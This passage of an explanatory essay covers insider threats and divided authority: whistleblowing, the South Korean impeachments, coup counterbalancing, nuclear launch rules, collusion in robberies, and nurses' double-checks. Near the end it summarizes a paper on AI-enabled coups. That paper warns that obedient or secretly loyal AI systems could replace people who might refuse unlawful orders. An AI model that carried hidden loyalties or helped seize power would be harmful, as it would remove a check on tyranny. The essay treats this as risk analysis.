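It remains unclear whether anyone recruited him. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports prosecutors' claims that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought his wife's ticket out of the country. On 24 November a judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying of the government's case, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now". Prosecutors asked another judge to send him back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) dates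 the hearing 3 December.

Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. That would help against someone like Ding, but less against a hidden recorder, which can pick up what executives say even if its owner isn't allowed to read their files.

### Dissent and whistleblowing

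Critics object that insider-threat programs discourage honest employees from disagreeing with their superiors or exposing wrongdoing. Disgruntlement is a standard warning sign, and an employee who objects to a policy can easily look disgruntled. Whistleblowers may also resemble spies for a time, since they collect documents outside their usual work, talk to outsiders and believe their employer is doing harm. If employees learn that the security office treats dissenters and whistleblowers as suspects, they may stop speaking up or reporting colleagues. Members of Teixeira's unit kept quiet partly because they did not trust security officials to respond sensibly.

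Defenders reply that a program can monitor what people do with files without monitoring their opinions. Executive Order 13587 bars the programs it creates from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Defenders can add that an employee with a safe way to report wrongdoing has less reason to give documents to journalists, as Edward Snowden did.

This reply is right in principle, but a log of copied files does not show why somebody copied them. The investigators who have to find out usually work for the organization that the whistleblower is accusing. The promise is more believable if an outside body, such as an independent inspector general, can hear the complaint and review any punishment. It would also help with persuaded insiders, who may sincerely describe themselves as whistleblowers. If an employee takes a false story about the company to an inspector,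 the inspector has a chance to check it before any harm is done.

The executive order covers government agencies and their classified networks, so employees of most private companies depend on other laws and their employer's policies. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

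The public accounts do not show who is right. Either way, colleagues who cannot tell which conversation broke the rules may say less to outside evaluators. A company can reduce that risk by stating in advance what staff may share with them, and by letting someone outside management review disputed dismissals.

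## Dividing authority in a state so that no official can act alone

A commander can suspend a launch officer who drinks, but nobody supervises a head of state in that way. Presidents appoint the people who run the security services, so an insider-threat program can do little about a president who has been bribed, blackmailed, deceived or won over. The safeguard against such a president has to be another body with its own authority and members the president cannot dismiss.

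### Madison's design

James Madison argued for the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays. In Federalist 47, from January 1788, he called it tyranny for the same people to hold all legislative, executive and judicial power, even if they were elected. Critics had complained that the Constitution mixed the three powers, since it let the president veto bills and the Senate reject appointments. Madison replied that partial mixing is harmless, and that the danger comes when whoever holds the whole of one power also holds the whole of another.

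Madison argues in Federalist 48 that each branch of government needs some power over the others to defend itself, because a boundary that exists only on paper will not hold. His examples are Virginia and Pennsylvania, where the legislatures had taken over decisions that the state constitutions left to the executive and the courts.

Federalist 51 adds that the departments should depend on one another as little as possible for their appointments and their pay. If the legislature could cut judges' salaries, Madison warns in the text reproduced in CSAC's *Federalist 51* (2023), their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". The Constitution also splits important acts into steps and gives the steps to different bodies:

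- Members of either house of Congress can propose a law, and both houses must pass it.
- The president can veto it, and two-thirds of each house can override the veto.
- The president carries it out through senior officials whom the Senate has to confirm.
- Judges decide what the law allows, and Congress can remove a president or a judge. The House of Representatives brings charges by a simple majority, which is called impeachment, and two-thirds of the Senate must convict.

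Different people choose these officials at different times. Representatives serve two years, presidents four and senators six. Judges serve for life, so they need no further favors from the president who nominated them. An outsider who controls a president and wants a new law must win over as many as 218 representatives and 51 senators. Keeping that president in office is much easier, because 34 of the 100 senators can prevent a conviction in an impeachment trial.

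Madison wanted each official to have "personal motives" to resist the other departments, so that the system would not depend on officials being honest. A senator who enjoys power has a reason to protect the Senate's powers, because they are also the senator's own. The second keyholder at a bank vault, by contrast, gains little personally by catching a colleague.

### When one party holds every branch

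The separation of powers depends on legislators caring more about their institution than about the party they may share with the president. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that they usually don't. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes the article as a challenge to an idea that every American schoolchild learns.

They argue that politicians mostly want to win elections and pass the policies they favor, and that both depend on the party. A senator from the president's party gains when the president succeeds and may lose their seat when the president is disgraced. Congress therefore checks the president vigorously when the opposing party controls it and weakly when the president's own party does. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) contrasts this with Madison's expectation that members of Congress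 would protect the power of Congress whoever was president.

The record of impeachments mostly supports Levinson and Pildes. The House impeached presidents four times between 1868 and 2021, and each time the president's opponents controlled it. At the last of the four trials, in February 2021, seven senators from Donald Trump's party voted to convict him, bringing the total to 57 votes, ten short of the number required.

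A two-person rule fails when a single influence compromises both people, and a shared political party can create the same weakness across separate offices. Whoever wins over the party's leaders gains influence in every office it holds. A hidden loyalty can also connect offices in this way, as with Italy's P2 lodge, a secret society with members in the ministries, the armed forces and parliament.

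Defenders of the constitutional design reply, among other things, that staggered terms stop a party from taking everything at once, since only a third of the Senate faces the voters in any election. This delays a takeover, but a party that wins two or three elections in a row can still control Congress and the presidency.

Another reply is that judges do not need the party once they are in office. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* counters that the judges who ruled against the Trump administration were mainly liberals, and that the conservative Supreme Court approved the administration's ban on travel from certain countries. The stronger evidence for judicial independence comes from July 1974, when the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over the tape recordings that ended his presidency. The vote was 8–0, and Nixon had appointed three of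 the eight justices.

Federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, creates officials whom the president can't dismiss. In January 2021 Trump asked Brad Raffensperger, who ran elections in Georgia, to "find" enough votes to reverse the result there. Raffensperger, a Republican who had supported Trump, refused. Georgia's voters had elected him, and only they or the state's own institutions could remove him.

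The United States has had divided government, with different parties controlling the presidency and at least one house of Congress, for most of the years since 1969. This makes the problem of one-party control less frequent but doesn't solve it, because a patient persuader can wait for an election that gives one party the presidency and both houses. Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the party out of power some tools of its own, as Germany does by letting a quarter of the members of its parliament force an inquiry.

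The objection holds for ordinary politics, but party loyalty may not survive when a president does something flagrantly wrong. South Korea has had two such cases in the past decade.

### Park Geun-hye and her confidante

Park Geun-hye became president of South Korea in February 2013. Her longtime friend Choi Soon-sil held no public office. According to the Constitutional Court's judgment, unofficially translated in *The Impeachment Opinion, Annotated* (TK, 2017), a presidential secretary passed confidential papers to Choi from January 2013 to April 2016. The papers included reports on appointments, documents for cabinet meetings and notes for a meeting with the US secretary of state. Choi edited documents, changed the president's schedule and recommended people for public posts.

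Choi also made money from the friendship. On Park's instructions, an aide set up two foundations for culture and sport, and large companies gave them 77.4 billion won (about $70 million at the time). Park and Choi decided how the foundations spent the money, and the companies had no say. Some of the contracts went to Choi's own firms.

It is unclear how far Choi persuaded Park and how far Park simply wanted to help her. The court found that Park had directed much of the scheme and hidden it, so she was not merely deceived. The case still shows that a private person can gain the use of an office without holding it, and that the other branches can do little about this when they don't know it is happening. In late 2014 the newspaper *Segye Ilbo* reported on a leaked document from Park's office about the influence of Choi's former husband. Park called the leak an attack on national order and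 demanded an investigation of it. The court concluded that her concealment had kept the National Assembly from checking her and the press from monitoring her.

The concealment failed in October 2016, when journalists revealed Choi's role. Crowds then filled the streets every weekend. Yun (2020), in *Impeachment of the President as Revolution under the Rule of Law*, writes that the Assembly acted slowly, and only as the protests grew. It introduced the impeachment bill on 3 December and passed it six days later with 234 of 300 votes. Only 172 members came from outside Park's party, so at least 62 of her party's 128 members must have voted against her.

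The vote suspended Park from office immediately. On 10 March 2017 all eight sitting justices of the Constitutional Court, including two she had appointed, voted to remove her, according to the Asan Institute's *Impeachment Ruling*. The court rejected most of the charges, either for lack of evidence or because they were not matters for an impeachment trial, and based its decision on the help she had given Choi.

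### Yoon Suk Yeol's six hours of martial law

Yoon Suk Yeol, elected president of South Korea in 2022, faced a National Assembly that his opponents controlled. At 10:29 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on television, the country's first in more than forty years. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, as the German broadcaster DW notes. The outcome depended on whether enough lawmakers could reach their chamber.

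According to Newsday's (2024) hour-by-hour account, riot police were holding back crowds outside the Assembly by 11 p.m., and helicopters then brought in troops. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey, asked citizens to come and help, and climbed a fence to get in. By around midnight more than 150 lawmakers had arrived, though many struggled to reach the main chamber, which staff barricaded from the inside. The speaker opened the session at 12:35 a.m., and at 1:02 the members voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon agreed at 4:20, and his cabinet lifted the decree about ten minutes later.

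The motion passed 190 to 0, but it needed 151 votes, a majority of all 300 members, so it would have failed if the police had kept out another 40 members.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol pressed police and military commanders to act against lawmakers. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict that Acting Chief Justice Moon Hyung-bae later read out, records that Yoon telephoned the national police chief six times. The chief then ordered a complete blockade of the National Assembly. Yoon also told the head of the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. The defense minister had the military counterintelligence chief track 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders.

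The votes that followed show the strength and limits of party loyalty. Only 18 of the 108 lawmakers in Yoon's party took part in the vote to end martial law. The opposition's 192 seats were enough to pass that motion, but impeachment needed 200 votes. The first attempt to impeach Yoon, on 7 December, failed because most of his party boycotted it. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 to 85, with 12 votes from his own party, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*. If Yoon's party had controlled the Assembly, probably neither motion would have passed so soon.

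On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove Yoon from office. He argued that he had declared martial law only to warn the public about an obstructive opposition. The justices accepted that he might sincerely have believed the opposition was paralyzing the country, but held that this did not entitle him to send troops.

The criminal cases continue:

- In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Both sides appealed, and prosecutors again asked for the death penalty, as ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) reports. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to 홍 and 이 (2026), in *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고(종합)*.
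- In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in a related case, the first final judgment against him (ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)).
- On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 for sending drones into North Korea. The judges found that he had hoped to provoke the North and so create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

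Yoon seems to have acted for his own ends, so he was probably not a compromised insider. The Assembly would have faced the same troops if someone else had persuaded him to send them.

### How fast each harm and each check moved

| Act | Speed of the harm | Speed of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Park shares state papers with Choi | More than three years, in secret | Impeachment about six weeks after the revelations, removal 91 days later |
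| Yoon sends drones into North Korea | Flights in 2024, before martial law | Conviction in 2026 |
| Yoon declares martial law | Troops at the Assembly within two hours | Vote after 2 hours 33 minutes, end of martial law after 6 hours, removal after 122 days |

Secrecy delayed the checks on Park far more than procedure did. Once the public knew about Choi, the Assembly and the court took less than five months to remove Park, but by then Park had been sharing papers with Choi for more than three years. Yoon announced martial law on television, so every lawmaker knew at once what to vote against. The drone flights were in one respect more dangerous than the martial law declaration, because they could have started a war before the Assembly had anything to vote on.

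The constitution also gave the Assembly a quick way to stop martial law. The Assembly could end it with 151 votes and without presenting evidence, whereas removing the president took 200 votes, a trial and the agreement of at least six justices. The three presidential impeachment cases so far lasted 63 days for Roh Moo-hyun, 91 for Park and 111 for Yoon (Hong, 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*).

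The case of South Korean president Roh Moo-hyun shows why removal should be slower. In 2004 the National Assembly impeached him after a political quarrel, and crowds came out to defend him. The Constitutional Court decided that his violations of the law were not grave enough to justify removal and returned him to office. If a legislature could remove a president in one night, someone trying to compromise officials would have a strong reason to target it too. South Korea suspends an impeached president while the court deliberates, whereas an impeached American president keeps every power unless the Senate convicts.

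### Rival armed forces

In Seoul, the soldiers and the police both answered to the president. Many rulers use what political scientists call counterbalancing. They maintain armed forces outside the military's chain of command, such as a presidential guard or a militarized police, so that no general can seize power without fighting another armed force.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has studied whether counterbalancing works. For *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin, 2020), she assembled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years and examined individual coup attempts on several continents. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. In an earlier article, *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018), she used sixteen case studies to examine why. She found more support for the theory that members of a separate force have their own reason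 to resist than for the theory that plotters find it hard to coordinate several forces. The first theory is close to what Madison hoped for from a separate branch of government.

Counterbalancing did not make coup attempts rarer. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin explains that it can provoke them, because soldiers resent a rival, and that it makes a failed coup more likely to turn into a civil war. Whether a ruler ends up safer depends on which effect is larger:

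chance of a successful coup = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. A new guard force can make attempts less likely to succeed but still increase the overall risk of a coup if resentment of the force provokes more attempts. In an invented example, a ruler faces a 5 percent chance of an attempt each year, and half of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of a successful coup is 2.5 percent. If the guard cuts the success rate to 30 percent but raises the chance of an attempt to 7 percent, the risk falls to 2.1 percent. If resentment raises the chance of an attempt to 9 percent, the risk rises to 2.7 percent.

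The evidence is limited because rulers who fear a coup are the most likely to create a second force, so countries with and without one also differ in other ways. The economist Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed the book for the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, wanted more statistical analysis, including a comparison of old and new ways of measuring counterbalancing. His own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

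A second armed force also protects the ruler rather than the constitution. It can help a president whose generals turn on him, but it may be useless if the president sends both forces against the legislature, as Yoon did. Guarding against that would require some armed bodies to answer to someone other than the president, as the police of American states and cities do.

### The order that needs no second judgment

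The South Korean Assembly voted in two and a half hours, which was fast for a legislature, but American missiles can leave their silos within minutes of an order. The president can legally give that order without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to join a launch crew, asked an instructor how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

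In August 1974, when Nixon was drinking and close to resigning, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before obeying any unusual order from the president, including one to use nuclear weapons. No law gave either man a veto. If Nixon had given such an order, commanders would have had to choose between the president and an official the president could dismiss. The instruction might have worked, but only because the commanders trusted Schlesinger. A defense secretary with worse motives could use the same method to take control of the weapons.

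Reformers have tried to replace this improvisation with a rule. Most of their proposals apply only to first use, meaning an American nuclear strike before an enemy has launched one. They differ mainly over who the second person should be.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, since 2016 | Congress, by a declaration of war that authorizes a nuclear strike | Slow and public |
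| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2018 | The defense secretary, to confirm that the order is valid, and the attorney general, to confirm that it is legal | The president chooses both and can dismiss them |
| Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, 2018 | The next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the speaker of the House | Both must be reachable at all times |

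The third proposal comes closest to Madison's approach. The president cannot dismiss either official, and different voters elect the speaker, who often belongs to the other party. The government already plans for people in the line of succession to take over in an emergency, so they are easier to reach than Congress as a whole.

Opponents answer that requiring a second person's consent would add delay when a president may have only minutes to decide. They also warn that an enemy might attack in the hope that the two would disagree, or try to kill one of them first. Allies who rely on American protection might doubt it and build their own nuclear weapons. Some lawyers also argue that Congress can't divide a power that the Constitution gives to the commander in chief.

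The argument about delay is strong for a reply to an attack but weak for first use, because the United States would then usually have hours or days. The two cases are hard to distinguish in practice, because somebody has to decide whether an attack has begun. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack that did not exist. A president who believed such a warning could order a "reply", and a rule that covered only first use wouldn't apply. The worry about allies is more persuasive, since the United States has long kept the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend them. But an ally may also fear an American president who starts a nuclear war on a mistaken belief. No court has had to settle the constitutional question.

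Congress has not adopted any of these proposals, and in 2026 the president still needs nobody's consent.

### Subordinates who refuse

A president cannot arrest a legislature alone. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, he needed pilots, drivers, police officers and soldiers, and some of them hesitated. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander had ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly building. Cho asked the commander to reconsider and told the troops following him to stop before the bridge to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's quick vote to demand an end to martial law to the resistance of citizens and to "the passive performance of duties by the military and police".

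No constitution lists subordinates' refusal to carry out orders among the powers of government, but the formal checks depend on it. A vote of 190 to 0 does not stop soldiers who are willing to ignore it. Refusal is also unreliable, since the police chief obeyed and some soldiers broke windows to get into the legislature.

Dividing authority offers more protection when a leader needs the help of more people. Suppose that each person needed for a plan has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, if the plan needs ten people, and 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, if it needs fifty. Real subordinates are less independent, because they watch one another and find it easier to refuse once a few others have. A leader can also replace one person who refuses, though replacing many takes time and reveals the plan.

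*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. Leaders who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do that work, a leader could use systems built to obey in place of people who might refuse. The paper also warns that somebody could train a system to be secretly loyal to one person, and that a small group with sole access to the best systems could plan a takeover with far more skill than its opponents. It recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group control the most capable ones.

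No government can yet replace its whole army or civil service with AI, and a robot would have had trouble at the Assembly's barricades. But even if AI systems only tracked the politicians, drafted the orders and directed the drones, fewer people would have a chance to object. AI systems might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than frightened conscripts if their developers trained them to. However, fifty copies of one model with the same instructions will probably all make the same decision. In the example above, the chance that none of fifty independent people refused was half of one percent. If the model has the same 10 percent chance of refusing as each person, the chance that no copy refuses is close to 90 percent.

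## How often the second person stopped the insider

The calculations for vault pairs, launch crews and subordinates all used an assumed chance that a second person would notice a wrong step or refuse to take part. Past cases are the obvious source of a realistic figure, and the table sorts some of the better-known ones by what happened to the second person.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| No rule required a second person | Edward Snowden, who copied secret files as an administrator; Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who could take documents without anyone's agreement; Bruce Ivins, who could work with anthrax alone at night |
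| The institution did not enforce its rule | A Nevada bank supervisor who opened the vault alone |
| The second person did not really check | The crews at Minot (2007), who assumed that others had checked the missiles |
| The insider deceived the second person | Bank tellers who lent a manager their terminals; the Securitas cash depot (2006); a New York prison (2015) |
| Both people were compromised | Brink's-Mat (1983); Indira Gandhi's guards (1984); a Russian nuclear weapons plant (1998); the Northern Bank (2004) |
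| A second person stopped or held up the act | A Chase Manhattan branch in New York (1972); Colonel Cho Sung-hyun in Seoul (2024); perhaps the submarine B-59 (1962) |

Most of the cases in the table are famous failures, so the number in each row can't be read as a rate. No two-person rule applied to Snowden or Ames, so their cases don't show that such a rule failed. The Nevada bank did have a rule that no employee could open the vault alone. *Insider Crime* (1990), a study of 62 crimes by Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues for the research organization RAND, reports that the bank failed to enforce the rule and a supervisor burgled the vault at night.

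In another RAND case, a bank manager hid illegal transfers by telling tellers he needed to borrow their terminals and identification numbers. They did not question his authority. The transfers appeared to involve several employees, but only the manager knew what was happening.

Deception also got robbers into the Securitas cash depot in southeast England, one of the 23 large robberies and attempts that *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015) examines. In February 2006 men dressed as police officers stopped the depot's manager on the road, while others collected his wife and child by telling them that he had been in an accident. The gang threatened to kill the family and took the manager to the depot. The guard in the control room knew the manager and could not tell that he was acting under threat, so he let him in with a man in police uniform, who then overpowered the guard.

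The New York case involved two employees of the Clinton prison. As Bunn and Sagan (2018) recount in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, a guard named Gene Palmer had built a relationship with some inmates to get information from them. He brought them hamburger meat without knowing that the other employee had hidden tools in it. Two prisoners later escaped.

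In August 1972 two gunmen took over a Chase Manhattan branch in New York at closing time. A personnel officer at the bank's headquarters happened to telephone the branch manager, sensed that something was wrong and alerted the police, who arrived before the robbers could leave. The siege lasted until the early hours, when the FBI killed one robber and captured the other. Nobody had designed the call as a safeguard, so the case is better evidence for having a colleague out of the attackers' reach than for any rule.

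### When two people failed together

On 26 November 1983, six armed and masked men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport with help from a guard, Anthony Black, whose sister lived with one of the robbers. According to Lafleur and colleagues, Black was also responsible for watching the security cameras that morning. The robbers tied up the staff, called by name the two men who could open the vault, and poured petrol over them. Mike Scouse, the security supervisor, later recalled that the robbers told him how to get into his own vault.

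One of the two was so frightened that he could not remember the recently changed combinations to the inner vaults, and those vaults stayed shut. But 76 boxes of gold were in the outer chamber, ready for shipment, and the robbers left with about £26 million in gold and diamonds.

Dividing the keys and combinations kept Black from opening the vault alone, but the arrangement still failed because he knew who held each part. An institution that divides a secret also needs to consider who can find out the keyholders' names.

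The Northern Bank robbery took longer. At about 10 p.m. on Sunday, 19 December 2004, three masked men came to the Belfast home of Chris Ward, a bank official. Two stayed with his family, and the third drove him to the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, where other gang members had already tied up McMullan and his wife. At about 11:30 the gang took McMullan's wife to a place he did not know. The robbers spent the night explaining to Ward and McMullan what they had to do, and left at 6:30 a.m.

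Neither man raised the alarm at work that day. That evening they let the robbers in, and the gang removed the money in two van trips. Pedersen reproduces a picture of Ward walking out of the bank with a sports bag full of cash.

At Ward's trial in 2008, prosecutors argued that the kidnapping of his family had been a sham, but he was acquitted. When the judge asked McMullan whether the robbers had needed dynamite, as in the movies, McMullan replied, "You just need to take someone's wife away from them." Given the acquittal, the case should be described as one of two coerced keyholders, rather than one coerced and one willing. Either man could have stopped the other, but both had reason not to because the robbers were holding their families. The two-person rule would also have failed if Ward had been a willing participant.

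Indira Gandhi's guards turned against her without being threatened. In June 1984 the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine. After Gandhi received death threats, officials put more guards around her house. H. D. Pillai, who ran her security, later admitted that they had been thinking about an attack from outside. Some officials wanted to move her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Bunn and Sagan report that she refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she did.

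On 31 October 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's guards shot her dead in the grounds of her house. Beant Singh, her favorite, had protected her for years, while Satwant Singh had joined her guard recently. According to the Indian Supreme Court's 1988 judgment in the case, Beant Singh had swapped duties with another officer, and Satwant Singh had obtained a post near the same gate by claiming that he had an upset stomach and needed to be near a lavatory. Their superiors had thus allowed the two men to arrange to be posted together.

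The court also upheld the conviction of Kehar Singh, an uncle of Beant Singh, for conspiring with the two guards. It relied on circumstantial evidence, including private conversations between the two relatives in the weeks before the killing, and many people have disputed the verdict. If the court was right, someone outside the guard force helped turn at least one of the guards; otherwise, anger over Amritsar was enough to bring them together.

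Much less is known about the Russian case. In December 1998 the Federal Security Service announced that it had prevented a theft by several insiders at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities. They had tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of material, and an official of the atomic energy ministry told Bunn in 2000 that it was highly enriched uranium. That could be enough for a bomb. The security service had reason to take the credit, and the published accounts that Bunn and Sagan cite don't establish whether an honest colleague reported the plot. The case therefore belongs with the conspiracies, even though the theft failed.

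### How common collusion is

Bunn and Sagan write that conspiracies made up approximately 10 percent of the crimes in the RAND database, but the RAND report's own counts are higher. Insiders conspired only with one another in 12 of the 62 crimes, or 19 percent, and several insiders worked with outsiders in 8 more. Altogether, 20 crimes, or 32 percent, involved more than one insider. It is unclear where the 10 percent figure comes from.

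None of these percentages is a good estimate for insider crime in general, because Hoffman and colleagues chose crimes that resembled a possible attack on a nuclear facility. They warn that their sample is selective. None of the victims had security comparable to a nuclear facility's. At a stricter site, conspiracies might be rarer because they are harder to carry out, or they might make up a larger share of insider crimes because a lone thief would have no chance.

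In most of the 12 insider conspiracies, each thief could already get to the goods without a partner. They conspired because it gave them courage. The RAND team quotes an earlier study that compared this to children saying "I'll do it if you will". The groups ranged from two people to about fifty. In one, airline baggage handlers who smuggled cocaine scared colleagues who knew into keeping quiet.

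This makes the assumption that employees fail independently seem less plausible. One dishonest employee may make another more likely to become dishonest, even without an outsider's involvement, and a large group can suppress the reports that would expose it.

Large robberies show the same pattern more strongly. Lafleur and colleagues found that heists with several insiders outnumbered heists with one. Of the 27 insiders they identified, 11 were coerced, the largest category. Only one of the 23 heists had two willing insiders. Robbers rarely needed two corrupt employees, because they could threaten anyone unwilling to help. However, Lafleur and colleagues chose famous or very large robberies, which probably attract gangs with the means to take hostages.

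Nuclear security specialists take collusion less seriously. In a survey published in 2014, Bunn and Eben Harrell questioned experts from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most of the experts agreed that a single insider was a highly credible threat. None gave that rating to a group of insiders, and only a few called an insider conspiracy even "somewhat credible". Many nuclear security systems therefore plan for just one insider.

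The Russian plot had taken place sixteen years before the experts' judgment, at the kind of site they were judging. They may still be right that a conspiracy is much rarer than a lone thief at a well-run plant. However, a designer who assumes that insiders fail independently will also conclude that conspiracies are very rare.

### What a second check adds in hospitals

Crimes are too rare to show how well people check one another day to day. Hospitals offer much better data, because many require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them, and the nurses do this thousands of times a year.

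For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and noted how the nurses did each check. A reviewer who did not know how the checks were done then compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

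| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: each nurse worked out the answer separately | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed: one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses almost always did the required double check, but hardly ever in the way that makes it useful. Where policy required the check, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check than without one. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so the result is consistent with no benefit. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

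For the other 1,577 doses a second check was optional, and nurses chose to make one 26 percent of the time. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for the doses they checked, and any errors were potentially less serious. Nurses who ask for a check because they are unsure probably pay more attention to it. They may also be more careful in general, which would lower the error rate even without the check. The required checks included only 36 independent ones, too few to show how well independent checking works.

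*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses in a simulated emergency identified more medication errors than nurses who checked alone. But nurses in a simulation know someone is testing them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found only three of good quality. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses followed the policy.

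Zhao and colleagues also collected reasons nurses skip or weaken the check. Often no second nurse is free, or somebody interrupts. Nurses under pressure drop the check when the risk seems low, each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of nurses on children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

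An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that an independent check catches 80 percent of wrong steps and a primed check catches 10 percent. With the shares observed in the children's hospital, the rule would catch

0.010 × 80% + 0.925 × 10% = about 10%

of wrong steps. A manager who looked only at the signatures would see a rule that nurses followed more than nine times out of ten.

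These nurses made honest mistakes, whereas a compromised insider hides the wrong step and can choose what to tell the partner. Primed checks are therefore probably even weaker against an insider than against an error. However, a thief who learns that a second person will be present may give up, and medication error counts can't measure that deterrent effect.

### Obeying and refusing

A second person who notices a wrong step still has to object, which is harder when the instruction comes from someone senior. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which a stranger calling himself "Dr. Smith" telephoned 22 nurses on their wards and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, the drug was not on the approved list, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders.

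Twenty-one of the 22 nurses prepared to give the capsules, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused, so asking staff how they would behave is a poor way to test a safeguard.

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson reported a similar experiment with a different result. Only two of the 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. This time the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, the order came in the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Any of these changes could explain the difference, and nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the decade between the experiments. Still, the result is encouraging for designers of two-person rules, because most of the nurses refused when they knew the task and could consult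 someone.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested the influence of colleagues more directly. In his experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, a researcher told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the recipient was an actor. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

In one variation, the volunteer sat beside two actors posing as fellow volunteers. One actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of the 40 real volunteers continued to the end. In another variation, somebody else delivered the shocks while the volunteer did a minor task, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

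In Milgram's experiments, volunteers were much more likely to refuse after seeing a colleague refuse, and more willing to help someone else give the shocks than to give them themselves. This supports giving both keyholders a direct part in a dangerous act. It also suggests that one honest person in a group can reduce the risk more than we would predict by assuming that each person fails independently. Later research in Milgram's archives found that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large difference between versions of the experiment. The colleagues who refused were also actors who did so openly, and a colleague who quietly goes home sick does not have the same effect.

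### The submarine B-59

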